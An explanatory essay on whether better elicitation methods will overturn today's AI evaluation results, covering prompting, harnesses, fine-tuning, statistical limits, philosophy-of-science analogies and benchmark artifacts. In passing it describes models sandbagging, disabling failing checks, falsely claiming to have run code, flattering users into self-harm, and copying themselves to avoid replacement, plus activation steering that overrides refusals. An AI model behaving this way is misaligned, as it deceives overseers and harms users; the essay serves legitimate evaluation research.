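# Will future elicitation methods expose failures that current AI evaluations miss?

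## What an AI evaluation shows, and what elicitation adds

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks or situations that a tester gives an AI model, and a rule for scoring what the model does. Companies, governments and independent organisations use evaluations to judge how capable a model is and whether it is safe to release. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and, with suitable software, operate a computer. Developers do not program these abilities directly, and nobody can yet reliably identify them by inspecting the finished model, so testers infer them from its behaviour.

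What a model does in a test depends partly on the tester. A model that fails a task after a one-line request may complete it when given clearer instructions, a set of tools or ten more attempts. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do or tends to do. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what a better method would draw out of the same model. If that gap is large for today's models, some of the results that companies and regulators rely on are wrong, and future methods will expose the errors.

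### What testers measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, draws on their work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It describes a common form of benchmark in which the tester asks the model hundreds of questions and a program scores the answers. Other benchmarks use practical work, such as software tasks that take a human professional from seconds to hours. The score measures how well the model did on those tasks. It has "construct validity" if it also reflects the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, and "external validity" if it carries over to ordinary use. These are the terms used in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,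 Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and their testing institutes.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests a model for abilities that could do serious harm if misused, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. It may use benchmark questions, practical exercises or an "uplift study", which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

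A behavioural safety evaluation puts a model in a position to do harm and records what it does. *PropensityBench* (2025), for example, tests what models would do if they had dangerous tools and were under pressure to use them. It found that more capable models were not inherently safer, and that models often avoided a risky action only when the signs of harm were explicit.

Developers compare evaluation results with thresholds set in advance to decide whether and how to release a model. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities (OpenAI, 2026). *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (Campus Technology, 2026) explains that, with suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit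 them across several well-protected systems without a person directing each step. Because Astra reached this level, OpenAI isolated the model more strictly, encrypted its stored copies, and planned to open the most advanced cyber functions only to a group of testers at first. If the evaluation had missed the capability, OpenAI would have had much less reason to take these precautions.

### Capability and propensity

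Dangerous-capability tests and behavioural tests measure different properties. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) say roughly that a model has a capability if it would usually succeed at the task when it tried, and that its propensities are its behavioural tendencies. A model may be able to explain how to make a bioweapon and still decline to do so. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also treats capabilities (such as offensive cyber skill) and propensities (such as lawlessness) as separate sources of risk, according to the law firm BCLP.

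How hard a tester should push depends on whether the test is meant to show what a model can do or what it tends to do. When testing capability, the tester can use any honest method and count the best result. Testing tendencies requires situations like those the model will meet in use, because enough pressure may produce conduct that would never occur there. In practice, task scores can reflect both. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that, among systems with similar capabilities, differences in tendencies such as risk aversion led to predictable differences in task scores.

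Asking a model what it would do is a weak way to measure a propensity. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young consider a short question that asks a model whether it would secretly copy itself to avoid being replaced. They contrast this with the stream of emails, chat messages and files that a model working in a company would receive, where the coming replacement is mentioned in one line among gossip about lunch and no one asks the model to choose whether to copy itself. They argue that answers to the question are a poor guide to how a model would act at work. This is plausible, though they concede that the evidence is preliminary.

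### How testers draw more out of a model

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, is the nearest thing to an official description of elicitation. It defines elicitation experiments as ones that unlock or enhance a model's latent abilities after training. Its techniques are better prompts, outside tools, choosing the best of several answers, software that guides the model through repeated steps, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. The protocol is a checklist with three aims. Experiments should be rigorous, with a proper baseline, a pilot study and no leakage of test data. Researchers should report their results, including failures, in a common format. They should also practise the craft well by fixing gross errors and trying every prompt technique that might help. UK AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance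 as much as five to twenty times more training computation would have. It also describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and says its methods transfer poorly from one model or task to another.

Prompting takes the fewest resources of any elicitation method. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, collected older results showing that trivial formatting changes shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points in some open models. In another test, changes such as relabelling the answer options from (A) to (1) moved the score by about five points.

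Next, evaluators can give the model tools, usually through a harness, the software that provides a model with tools, memory and repeated attempts. If a model writes a program without running it, a single mistake can make it fail. With a command line, the model can run the program, read the error message and correct the mistake. METR (2024), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, treated a command line, step-by-step reasoning and a way to manage long tasks as the minimum in its guidelines for testing dangerous capabilities. It described its recommendations as informed guesses.

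Repeated attempts raise the score. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.9^k, or 41% for five attempts and 65% for ten. Testers call this chance pass@k. It describes what an attacker could achieve only if the attacker can tell which attempt worked, which is easy for a break-in and much harder for a laboratory procedure.

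Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Greenblatt and Roger (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to hide certain skills unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to bring the skills back without the password.

Testers can also change the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Suppose a model refuses chemistry questions. A tester can record the activity on questions it refuses and on questions it answers, then ask the chemistry questions again while subtracting the typical difference. If the model now answers correctly, it already had the knowledge. UK AISI's published list of techniques includes neither this method nor fine-tuning, and both need deeper access than an ordinary user has.

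Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability. A tester who tries a hundred prompts and reports the best score on the same questions has partly fitted the prompt to those questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends tuning on roughly 70–80% of the items and reporting results only on items held out from tuning.

How much elicitation is enough has become a legal question. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU code requires companies that sign it to use "at least state-of-the-art" methods, and these must match what likely misusers could manage. This rule is sensible, but methods keep improving, so a company can comply fully and still publish a result that next year's methods contradict.

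### Why success and failure carry different weight

A genuine success shows that a capability exists. If a model breaks into a test system once in fifty attempts, with no leaked answer to help it, then it can do so given fifty attempts, whatever its average score. A failure may mean that the model lacks the skill, but the model may also have misread an instruction, put a correct answer in the wrong format or refused without saying so, or the company hosting it may have served a degraded version. So the best observed result is a lower bound on what the model can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that current tests cannot rule out a harmful capability.

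Fine-tuning complicates this asymmetry because training can teach a skill as well as reveal one. If a model learns to write exploits from 10,000 worked examples, its later success is weak evidence of what it could do before. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that models with and without a latent skill can start from the same score and both improve with training, so accuracy alone does not distinguish them. The difference matters for safety because an attacker with few resources can bring out a latent skill much more easily than teach a missing one.

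Their proposal is to measure how much the model had to absorb. The tester presents n training examples in turn and, before each update, records the model's loss, which is the number of bits needed to encode the right answer using the model's own predictions. From the total the tester subtracts what n fresh examples would cost the finished model:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ is the loss on example i before the model trains on it, L_test(θ*) is the trained model's average loss on fresh examples, and EDL stands for excess description length. Suppose two models train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of one bit per answer, and both end at 0.1 bits. The first drops to 0.1 after ten examples, so its total loss is 109 bits and its EDL is 9. The second improves evenly over the whole set, so its total is about 550 bits and its EDL is 450. Their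 scores before and after training are identical, but only the second model had much to learn. EDL probably cannot settle every case, since a model may also need few bits to learn a simple new rule.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to propensities. It restricts how much of the model training may change, on the hypothesis that a behaviour already present needs less change than a new one. The team tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Their ordinary test prompts showed no sign of this, although a large automated search by other researchers had found prompts that trigger it. Kane and colleagues then trained the model on examples of the behaviour while updating only 5% of the adjustable parameters, the numbers that training sets. The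 model reached 64% of the score that unrestricted training gave. For two behaviours that the search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero. This difference disappeared when all the parameters could change.

This result is promising for detecting missed behaviour, but the method has important limits. The tester must already suspect a particular behaviour and needs other behaviours or models for comparison. Kane and colleagues also have not compared the method with rival methods in a realistic audit.

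### What a clean result allows

Many safety results take the form of a count: so many trials, no failures. Suppose the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent. The chance of n clean trials is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A product used a million times could still fail up to 1,000 times. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million clean trials. Independent trials are also hard to get, because 3,000 rewordings of 100 questions provide less information than 3,000 different questions.

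Even this modest guarantee holds only if the trials resemble use and the model behaves the same way in both. Kane and colleagues report that Gemma 3, an open model from Google, tends to express apparent distress only after several turns of conversation, so any number of single-question trials could miss it. Attackers' inputs also differ from the trials, because attackers deliberately search for inputs that make the model fail. The model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Extra trials reduce the statistical error but fix neither problem.

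### Three ways to be wrong, and what counts as overturned

An evaluation can miss a capability. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation techniques, notes many cases in which people drew latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release.

An evaluation can miss how readily a model does something it is plainly able to do. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to detect how excessively its model GPT-4o flattered and agreed with users. As a result, according to Casper and colleagues, the model affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm.

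A model can also get a good score for the wrong reason. It may have seen the questions in training, looked up the answers online or disabled the checks that its program was failing. The score then overstates the model's capability. On a safety test, the same kind of error hides a danger, as when a model appears harmless because it did not understand the harmful task.

An overturned result is an accepted score or verdict that a later method contradicts without any change to the model or system measured. A higher score by a newer model therefore does not overturn an earlier result, and neither does a success after fine-tuning that taught the skill. Whether a score from a new harness overturns an earlier result depends on what the original testers claimed. Suppose a model solved 20% of the tasks without tools and later solved 60% with them. The later score overturns a conclusion that the model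 could not do the work, but not a report that it solved 20% without tools.

Developers sometimes make the right comparison themselves by testing the same model on old and new versions of an evaluation. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI noted in Astra's safety documentation that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and added Astra's results on the new versions. Because the model is the same, any difference between the old and new results comes from the tests or from chance. A small difference might not change the conclusion OpenAI drew from the earlier results.

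## The argument that unforeseen methods will overturn today's results

OpenAI could compare Astra's results on old and new evaluations because the new ones already existed. Nobody can run that comparison with a method that does not exist yet, so the argument for expecting such methods to matter relies on past cases in which researchers accepted results that better methods later contradicted. Researchers may be accepting such results again.

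### The premises and three possible conclusions

The argument runs as follows:

1. Testers accepted certain results that later methods overturned.
2. Those testers could not have foreseen the later methods.
3. Today's testers are not clearly better placed than their predecessors were.
4. So methods that today's testers cannot foresee will overturn some of the results they now accept.

The historical premise is the safest part of the argument. The claim about foresight is easy to overstate, because testers sometimes knew of a better method but lacked the time or money to use it. A larger budget would have prevented those errors, but not errors that only an unknown method could reveal. Most of the disagreement is about whether today's testers are better placed than earlier ones.

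The word "some" in the conclusion also covers claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a later method will contradict at least one accepted result, which can be likely even when each result is unlikely to be contradicted. If people accept 200 results, and each has an independent 1% chance of being contradicted, the chance that at least one will be is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

A stronger claim is that at least one of the errors will matter to a decision, such as whether to release a model or how tightly to guard it. If only one overturned result in twenty matters that much, the chance for each result drops to 0.05%, and the chance of at least one such case among the 200 is about 10%. These numbers are invented, and real results are not independent, since one new method can overturn many of them at once. Long periods with no overturned results are therefore more likely, but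 a year in which some are overturned will tend to include more of them.

The strongest claim is that some models testers placed well below a danger threshold will turn out to have been well above it. A large change in a score doesn't by itself show this. If the threshold is 50%, a rise from 2% to 20% changes no decision, while a rise from 48% to 52% does.

### Abandoned theories and unconceived alternatives

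Philosophers of science have argued about a similar inference for more than a century. In the 1890s several public intellectuals, including the novelist Leo Tolstoy, cited discarded theories as a reason to distrust current ones. The physiologist Charles Richet replied with a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* recounts. In 1823 two researchers failed to isolate the colouring matter of blood, and they wrote that their failure made it almost certain that nobody ever would. Within forty years, chemists had isolated and analysed the substance, which was haemoglobin. Richet drew the optimistic lesson that scientists should not declare a question unanswerable. A tester of AI models might draw a less comfortable one, since the two researchers had treated their own failure as evidence about what anyone could do.

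Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) gave the argument its best-known modern form. Laudan was arguing against scientific realism, the view that successful theories are probably at least roughly true. He listed a dozen theories that succeeded in their day but whose central entities, according to current science, never existed. These entities include phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, and the ether through which light supposedly travelled. Augustin Fresnel's version of the ether theory correctly predicted a bright spot at the centre of a disc's shadow. Laudan guessed that for every highly successful past theory whose entities scientists still believe in, there were half a dozen whose entities they don't. Philosophers use the term "pessimistic induction" for the inference from this record that current theories are probably false.

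The philosopher Kyle Stanford, who wrote *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), was more interested in why the old theories had looked so secure. His answer, as Votsis summarises it in a review, is that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of the day supported about equally well. Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. It threatens eliminative inference, which Konstantinou (2022), in a seminar handout on Stanford's work, defines as drawing a conclusion by excluding all its competitors. Such an inference is reliable only if the true answer was among the candidates.

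A clean capability result is an inference of this kind. When a model fails a task, the tester checks that the instructions were clear, that the tools worked and that the model did not simply refuse, and then concludes that the model lacks the skill. If nobody has thought of the real cause, the tester can rule out every known explanation and still be wrong. This argument fits AI evaluation better than Laudan's list does, because it explains how the error happens and does not depend on counting past failures. But it does not show that the errors are large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about science, that if new theories keep much of the content of old ones, the alternatives nobody had conceived turn out to be less radical than the argument implies.

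The reply that matters most here is that later science has passed far harder tests. Fahrbach, in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, uses the number of journal articles as a rough measure of scientific work. That number has doubled every 15 to 22 years for three centuries. If n is the number of doublings since a given date, the share of all articles that appeared after that date is

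r = 1 − 1/2^n.

If the total number of publications doubles every 20 years, it has doubled twice in the last 40, so 75% of everything ever published dates from that period. Fahrbach estimates that scientists have done at least 95% of all their work since 1915 and at least 80% since 1950. Scientists abandoned every theory on Laudan's list more than a century ago, so his evidence comes from the first 5% of the work. Fahrbach finds practically no reversals among the most successful theories of the past 50 to 80 years, such as evolution or the germ theory of disease.

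Two objections to Fahrbach also apply to AI. Brad Wray points out that a scientist in 1950 could have made the same argument for the theories of the previous sixty years and, on Wray's reading of the history, would have been wrong. Florian Müller doubts that ten times as many articles means ten times as much testing, because basic results take little effort and later progress takes more. Fahrbach still seems right about evolution. Biologists have been testing it for more than 150 years, so it would be strange to think it as likely to be overturned as the phlogiston theory was.

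AI evaluations have no long track record. A company may test a model for a few weeks before release and replace it within a year. Research on evaluation has grown quickly, but each new model starts out untested, and a method that worked on its predecessor may not work on it.

Fahrbach allows that some fields are less settled and gives clinical research as an example. A review followed up 49 clinical studies, each cited more than 1,000 times. Later studies that were at least as large and as well controlled contradicted 16% of the results and found weaker effects for another 16%. Fahrbach does not count these reversals against his argument, because each result rested on a single study and so was never among the best-supported theories. One team's evaluation of one model is also a single study, so its results would not be among them either.

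He distinguishes a strong pessimistic induction, which concludes that most current theories (say 90%) will be overturned, from a weak one, which concludes that a significant fraction (say 20%) will be. AI evaluation can currently support only the weak form. The clinical figure of one-third is not an estimate for AI models, but it is a better starting point than Laudan's six to one, because the reviewers picked the studies for being widely cited, not for having failed.

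### What young infants know about hidden objects

Developmental psychologists overturned a famous conclusion about young infants by studying them with a different method. In the 1930s the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget studied whether infants understand that an object still exists when they cannot see it. He showed an infant an attractive toy, then covered the toy with a cloth. Before about eight months, infants who could grasp a visible toy did not try to lift the cloth. Piaget concluded that, for them, an object out of sight no longer existed.

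Slightly older infants did search, but after finding a toy several times in one place, they would watch Piaget hide it in a second place and then look for it in the first. He took this as a sign that they still did not think of the object as existing on its own.

But his task required more than this knowledge. An infant also had to work out that removing one thing was a way to get another, and then carry out both movements in order. An infant who knew where the toy was but could not yet plan this sequence would have failed in the same way as one who had forgotten the toy.

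Renée Baillargeon, working with Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman in 1985 and on her own in 1987, tested infants without requiring them to reach. She relied on their tendency to gradually lose interest in a repeated event and look longer at a new or unexpected one. The infants first watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they looked at it much less. Then the experimenter placed a box behind the screen, where the rising screen would hide it. In the possible event, the screen stopped when it reached the box. In the impossible event, it swung through the full 180 degrees as if the box had vanished.

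The infants had already grown bored with the full swing, so if they cared only about new movement, they should have looked longer when the screen stopped early. Instead, they looked longer at the full swing, but only when a box stood in the screen's path. In the 1987 experiments, the effect appeared in infants of four and a half months, and in those of three and a half months who had lost interest quickly during the first phase. These infants were about half the age at which Piaget's infants began to search.

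Critics replied that long looking may have little to do with knowledge. A full swing contains more movement than a partial one. In 1999, Susan Rivera, Ann Wakeley and Jonas Langer showed the events to infants of about five months without boring them first, and the infants looked longer at the full swing whether or not a box was in the way. Other researchers argued that infants who have not completely lost interest in an event tend to prefer it because it is familiar. They would then look longer at the full swing even if they had no belief about the box. Marshall Haith objected more generally that an infant might keep a fading sensory trace of the box, enough to affect where it looks, without knowing that the box is there.

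These explanations make different predictions, so experimenters could test them. If the effect came from incomplete boredom, it should vanish without the first phase. In 2004 Su-hua Wang, Baillargeon and Laura Brueckner left that phase out, using other events with hidden objects, and four-month-olds still looked longer at the impossible ones. Bruce Hood and Peter Willatts had already used darkness in 1986 to hide an object without putting a cloth in the way. They showed five-month-olds the object, turned off the lights and found that the infants reached more often towards the place where it had been.

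Some later evidence still supported Piaget. In 1997 Yuko Munakata and colleagues taught seven-month-olds a simple action that brought a toy within reach. The infants used it more when they could see the toy through a transparent screen than when an opaque one hid it, although the movements required were the same. Difficulty with planning therefore cannot fully explain Piaget's result. Many psychologists now accept that young infants keep some representation of hidden objects, but they still disagree about how strong it is and whether it counts as knowledge.

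Piaget's observation has held up: infants of that age don't lift the cloth. Later work undermined his conclusion, but that took around fifty years, and researchers then argued for about twenty more over whether the new measure was valid. A new way of testing AI models needs the same scrutiny. If a researcher builds a detector that uses a model's internal activity to identify a hidden intention to deceive, the researcher has to show that the signal disappears when the model has nothing to hide, as Baillargeon did by taking the box out of the screen's path. Without such a control, the detector may be responding to the topic of the conversation, and the earlier test that found no deception may be correct.

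### Why testing behaviour gives no upper bound

The historical argument does not rule out that AI testers could end the cycle by testing thoroughly enough. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that they cannot, at least while they infer capabilities from behaviour. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. They accept that an evaluation can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities, but argue that more thorough testing of the same kind will never establish an upper bound.

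One reason to expect unforeseen methods to overturn today's results is that testers have no principled way to tell when they have drawn out everything a model can do. Apollo Research, which runs evaluations itself, writes in *The Evals Gap* (2024) that evaluators cannot quantify "how hard we tried". A model can also improve after the test through further training or better software. Barnett and Thiergart's main example is Project Naptime, a Google harness that greatly raised an existing model's score on a security benchmark.

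Another reason is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a skill from the material it is given during a task, without any change to the model. A model that falls a little short on each part of a dangerous task might learn what it lacks from a manual or from its own earlier attempts. Small gains on each part can multiply. If an attack has five steps and a model succeeds at each one half the time, it completes the whole attack in about 3% of attempts. If its success rate on each step rises to 80%, it completes the attack in about 33% of attempts.

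They also point out that testers look only for dangers they have thought of. A language model that also learned from genomic data, for example, might recognise biological threats that no human expert had considered, so no one would have written a test for them. Many safety frameworks try to gain time by watching for precursors, milder abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. A better elicitation method could reveal the precursor and the dangerous ability together, in which case watching for precursors would gain no time.

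How much this matters depends on whether a person or the model itself might use the capability. To assess human misuse, testers need to know only what an attacker could get out of the model, which may be much less than everything it can do. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluations could in principle establish this. But a model pursuing harmful aims of its own might use abilities that no human has managed to bring out. Fine-tuning is of limited help here, because a tester can train a model on known types of security flaw but not on a type that only the model has discovered.

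This argument is convincing as a claim about proof, but "cannot" is too strong if it suggests that failed attempts give testers no evidence. Apollo Research concedes in a footnote that absence of evidence is some evidence of absence. Nobody seriously expects a new harness to let GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, plan and carry out a cyberattack on a bank. That confidence rests partly on the model's small size and on years of attempts to improve it, not only on the 2019 tests. It is still a kind of upper bound, and it holds because GPT-2 is so far from dangerous capability. The newest models, whose results matter most, are much closer to the thresholds and have had the least scrutiny.

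A companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), proposes a rule that does not depend on settling this point. It says regulators should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate. Barnett and Thiergart think that many of these assumptions cannot currently be well justified. Under the rule, a developer would at least have to explain why a model's failure on a test is good evidence that nobody else will get it to succeed.

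### Forecasts in place of guarantees

Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, partly accepts this argument. He considers it impossible to give a strict guarantee, almost like a mathematical proof, that a model will not behave in a certain way under any future elicitation technique. But he thinks the field can achieve probabilistic forecasts that give a range for what the model might turn out to do.

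He proposes agreeing on a threshold in advance and comparing it with the upper end of the forecast. If the 95% upper bound crosses the threshold, the developer treats the model as dangerous even though nobody has seen it do the dangerous thing. The forecast would start from the money, labour and computing power that the testers used, and estimate what ten, a hundred or a thousand times as much could achieve, allowing for progress in methods.

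Suppose testers score 30% on a set of hacking tasks after spending $100,000 and 40% after spending $1 million. If each tenfold increase in spending keeps adding ten points, they would score 60% after spending $100 million. Suppose also that in 95% of earlier forecasts of this kind, the actual result was at most 15 points above the forecast. The upper bound is then 75%. If the threshold is 70%, the developer should guard the model as if it had crossed it, even though the highest score observed so far is 40%.

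This is an improvement on reporting only the 40%. It also shows that the argument's weakest conclusion, that some results will be overturned, proves little. Perfectly calibrated 95% bounds still fail one time in twenty. Across 20 independent results, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Some results would therefore be overturned even if testers forecast well, and only more failures than expected would show that they were overconfident.

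An unforeseen method can break a trend in spending, because the trend only describes what happens when people do more of what they already know how to do. It is still unclear whether gains from elicitation are regular enough to forecast. Hobbhahn proposes recording how wrong past predictions were and widening the forecast range accordingly. That works for surprises of an ordinary size, but a few years of records are little help in predicting a surprise that comes once in fifty years, as in Piaget's case. Forecasts will therefore be least reliable for large errors, which matter most.

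### When elicitation does limit the risk

A safety decision may not require an upper bound on everything a model could ever do. In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, Joshua Clymer sets a narrower goal. He defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that puts an upper limit on how badly particular models will score on some measure of risk in a particular setting. The measure could be the number of hidden security holes that a coding model inserts into its company's software each month. Testers build a similar task, get the models to do as well on it as possible, and extrapolate from the result to the setting they care about.

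If the danger comes from people, the cap holds only if the testers are more capable than the people they stand in for. Clymer imagines 100 full-time contractors trying to misuse a model. They would probably outnumber the lone terrorists using it, and each is probably more skilled, so if the contractors fail, the terrorists probably will too. But Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testers can match a government intelligence service, or even find out what it is capable of.

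The setting must also stay fixed, because no team can match what the entire machine-learning research community will discover over the coming years. Clymer therefore treats a changing world as a series of short, stable periods. The developer tests the model under present conditions and repeats the test as new harnesses and training methods appear. The testers keep their lead over the terrorists because they can read the same publications. The model's software must remain secure on the developer's servers, because otherwise the developer cannot respond when a repeated test gives a worse result.

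Repeated testing considerably weakens the argument from unforeseen methods for risks of misuse by attackers. A powerful technique invented in 2028 may overturn a result accepted in 2026, but no harm need follow if the developer notices before attackers use it. This protection disappears once a model's weights (the numbers that make up the finished system) have been published or stolen, because nobody can recall the copies even if a new test reveals the danger. The protection also depends on how often the developer repeats the test. With a test every six months, attackers may have up to six months to use a new technique first.

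Limiting what the model might do of its own accord is harder. Clymer considers a "helpful-only" model, one trained to comply with every request, and asks when prompting it would reveal its full ability. The developer must first list the ways the model might underperform. It might sandbag (deliberately do badly), retain some aversion to harmful tasks, or imitate how a human would do the task when it could do better in its own way. The developer then argues that training has removed most of these behaviours and that the rest are unlikely. Redwood Research labels the first step a claim that the developer has "adequately enumerated" the possibilities, and Kyle Stanford's problem applies to that step.

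Clymer worries less about deceptive models than about what he calls boring failures. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did. Training such an agent to copy human demonstrations could make it perform worse, and a tester would then underestimate its abilities without any deception. Clymer thinks the effectiveness of elicitation is ultimately a messy empirical question. His conclusion is less dramatic than Barnett and Thiergart's, and it seems closer to the truth for misuse, where the conditions can sometimes be met. For models acting on their own, the two positions are similar.

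### Selective memory, better methods and a claim that nobody could refute

People remember the results that were overturned, but a list of reversals, whether Laudan's or one compiled for AI, doesn't show how many results survived. When Moti Mizrahi drew 40 scientific theories at random from a collection of 124, he counted 72% as accepted, 15% as abandoned and 12% as still under debate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. That is far from six failures for every success. His count has a weakness, though, because theories that scientists now accept may still be overturned.

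Nobody has drawn a comparable sample of AI evaluations to measure how often results are overturned. That rate is R/(R + N), where R is the number of results overturned and N is the number that survived. Selective memory leads people to overestimate R. But N is also hard to count, since most clean results stand only because no one has rechecked them with a better method. A fair count would include only results that someone had seriously rechecked. The objection about selective memory therefore does little to weaken the claim that some results will be overturned, but it considerably weakens any claim that large errors are common.

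Another objection is that testing methods are improving. Testers add a technique to their standard methods each time a result is overturned, and those who now give a model tools, repeated attempts and fine-tuning will not repeat the errors of those who used a single prompt. This is true, and it should make each test less likely to miss a given capability. But the share of clean results that are wrong may not fall, because the models are changing too.

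Imagine an early test that misses a dangerous capability in 10% of the models that have it and never raises a false alarm. If 2% of models have the capability, about 0.2% of the clean results are wrong. Now suppose that testers halve the miss rate to 5%, but half of all models have the capability. The share of clean results that are wrong is

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 4.8%.

Although the test is twice as good, a clean result is more than twenty times as likely to be mistaken. Peter Lewis used the same arithmetic to defend scientific realism. If true theories are rare, even a reliable test of truth will pass more false theories than true ones, so a long list of successful false theories does not prove that the test is bad. The arithmetic is less reassuring for AI, because testers' work can improve every year while their clean results deserve less trust.

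Appealing to maturity can also be circular. Laudan complained that realists tended to define a mature science as one whose new theories preserve the old ones, which makes it true by definition that mature sciences do not overturn their past. A developer who calls an evaluation mature should be able to give a reason other than that nobody has yet contradicted it, such as a record of correctly predicting what later testers would find.

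The last objection is the most serious for anyone who wants to use the argument. "Some method, some day, will overturn some result" is compatible with anything that could happen. If ten years pass without a reversal, its defender can ask for another ten. The claim also applies equally to every model, so a regulator could not use it to distinguish a model that barely missed a threshold from one that never came close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly objects that the pessimistic induction, taken on its own, makes all the evidence for a particular theory irrelevant and leaves scientists no reason to collect any. It recommends weighing the evidence for each theory against the record of science as a whole.

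For AI evaluation, this means attaching a date, a sample and a budget to the claim. An independent group could randomly choose 60 safety results that developers relied on in 2026 and record which decision each one supported. In 2028, another team could retest the same models with the best methods then available. If all 60 results held up, the 3/n rule from the previous section would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 5% for methods known by 2028. If several failed, and one of those had supported a release that the developer would otherwise have refused, the retest would have found a failure that mattered. Developers may have retired the models by then, so someone would have to arrange now to preserve them and give the team access.

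## Benchmark scores that were later reinterpreted

A retest in 2028 would need the original models. But researchers have reinterpreted several accepted results without a retest, by re-examining the questions or the scoring rule.

### Guessing the answer from half the question

In natural language inference, a system is given a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and a hypothesis, such as "There are animals outdoors". It must label whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Many researchers treated success at this task as a sign that a system understood language.

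Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, paid about 2,500 online workers to write sentences for a dataset called SNLI. Each worker saw a photograph's caption, but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions, called hypotheses: one definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one definitely false. This produced 570,152 pairs of original and new captions. Other workers relabelled about a tenth of the pairs, and for 98% of those, at least three of the five people who had judged the pair agreed on its label.

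Systems soon came within a few percentage points of human accuracy, so *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced a harder dataset, MultiNLI. It has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten kinds of text, including fiction, government reports and telephone calls. Workers wrote the hypotheses in almost the same way as before.

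The relabelling showed that most individual labels were right, but it could not reveal workers' writing habits across thousands of sentences. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found many such habits. To write a false caption, workers often used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Cats were common in false captions, probably because so many photographs showed dogs. For a caption that might be true, workers tended to add a purpose or an adjective. For a true one, they replaced a specific word with a general one. The instructions may have encouraged this, since their examples replaced "dogs" with "animals" and added "to catch a stick".

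Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. If the task required comparing two sentences, this classifier should have done little better than always choosing the most common label, which is right 34–35% of the time. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, and 53.9% and 52.3% on MultiNLI's two test sets. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a neural network and got 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI. On one of the eight other datasets they tried, the network scored 86.6% from the hypothesis alone, above the best published result of 80.6%.

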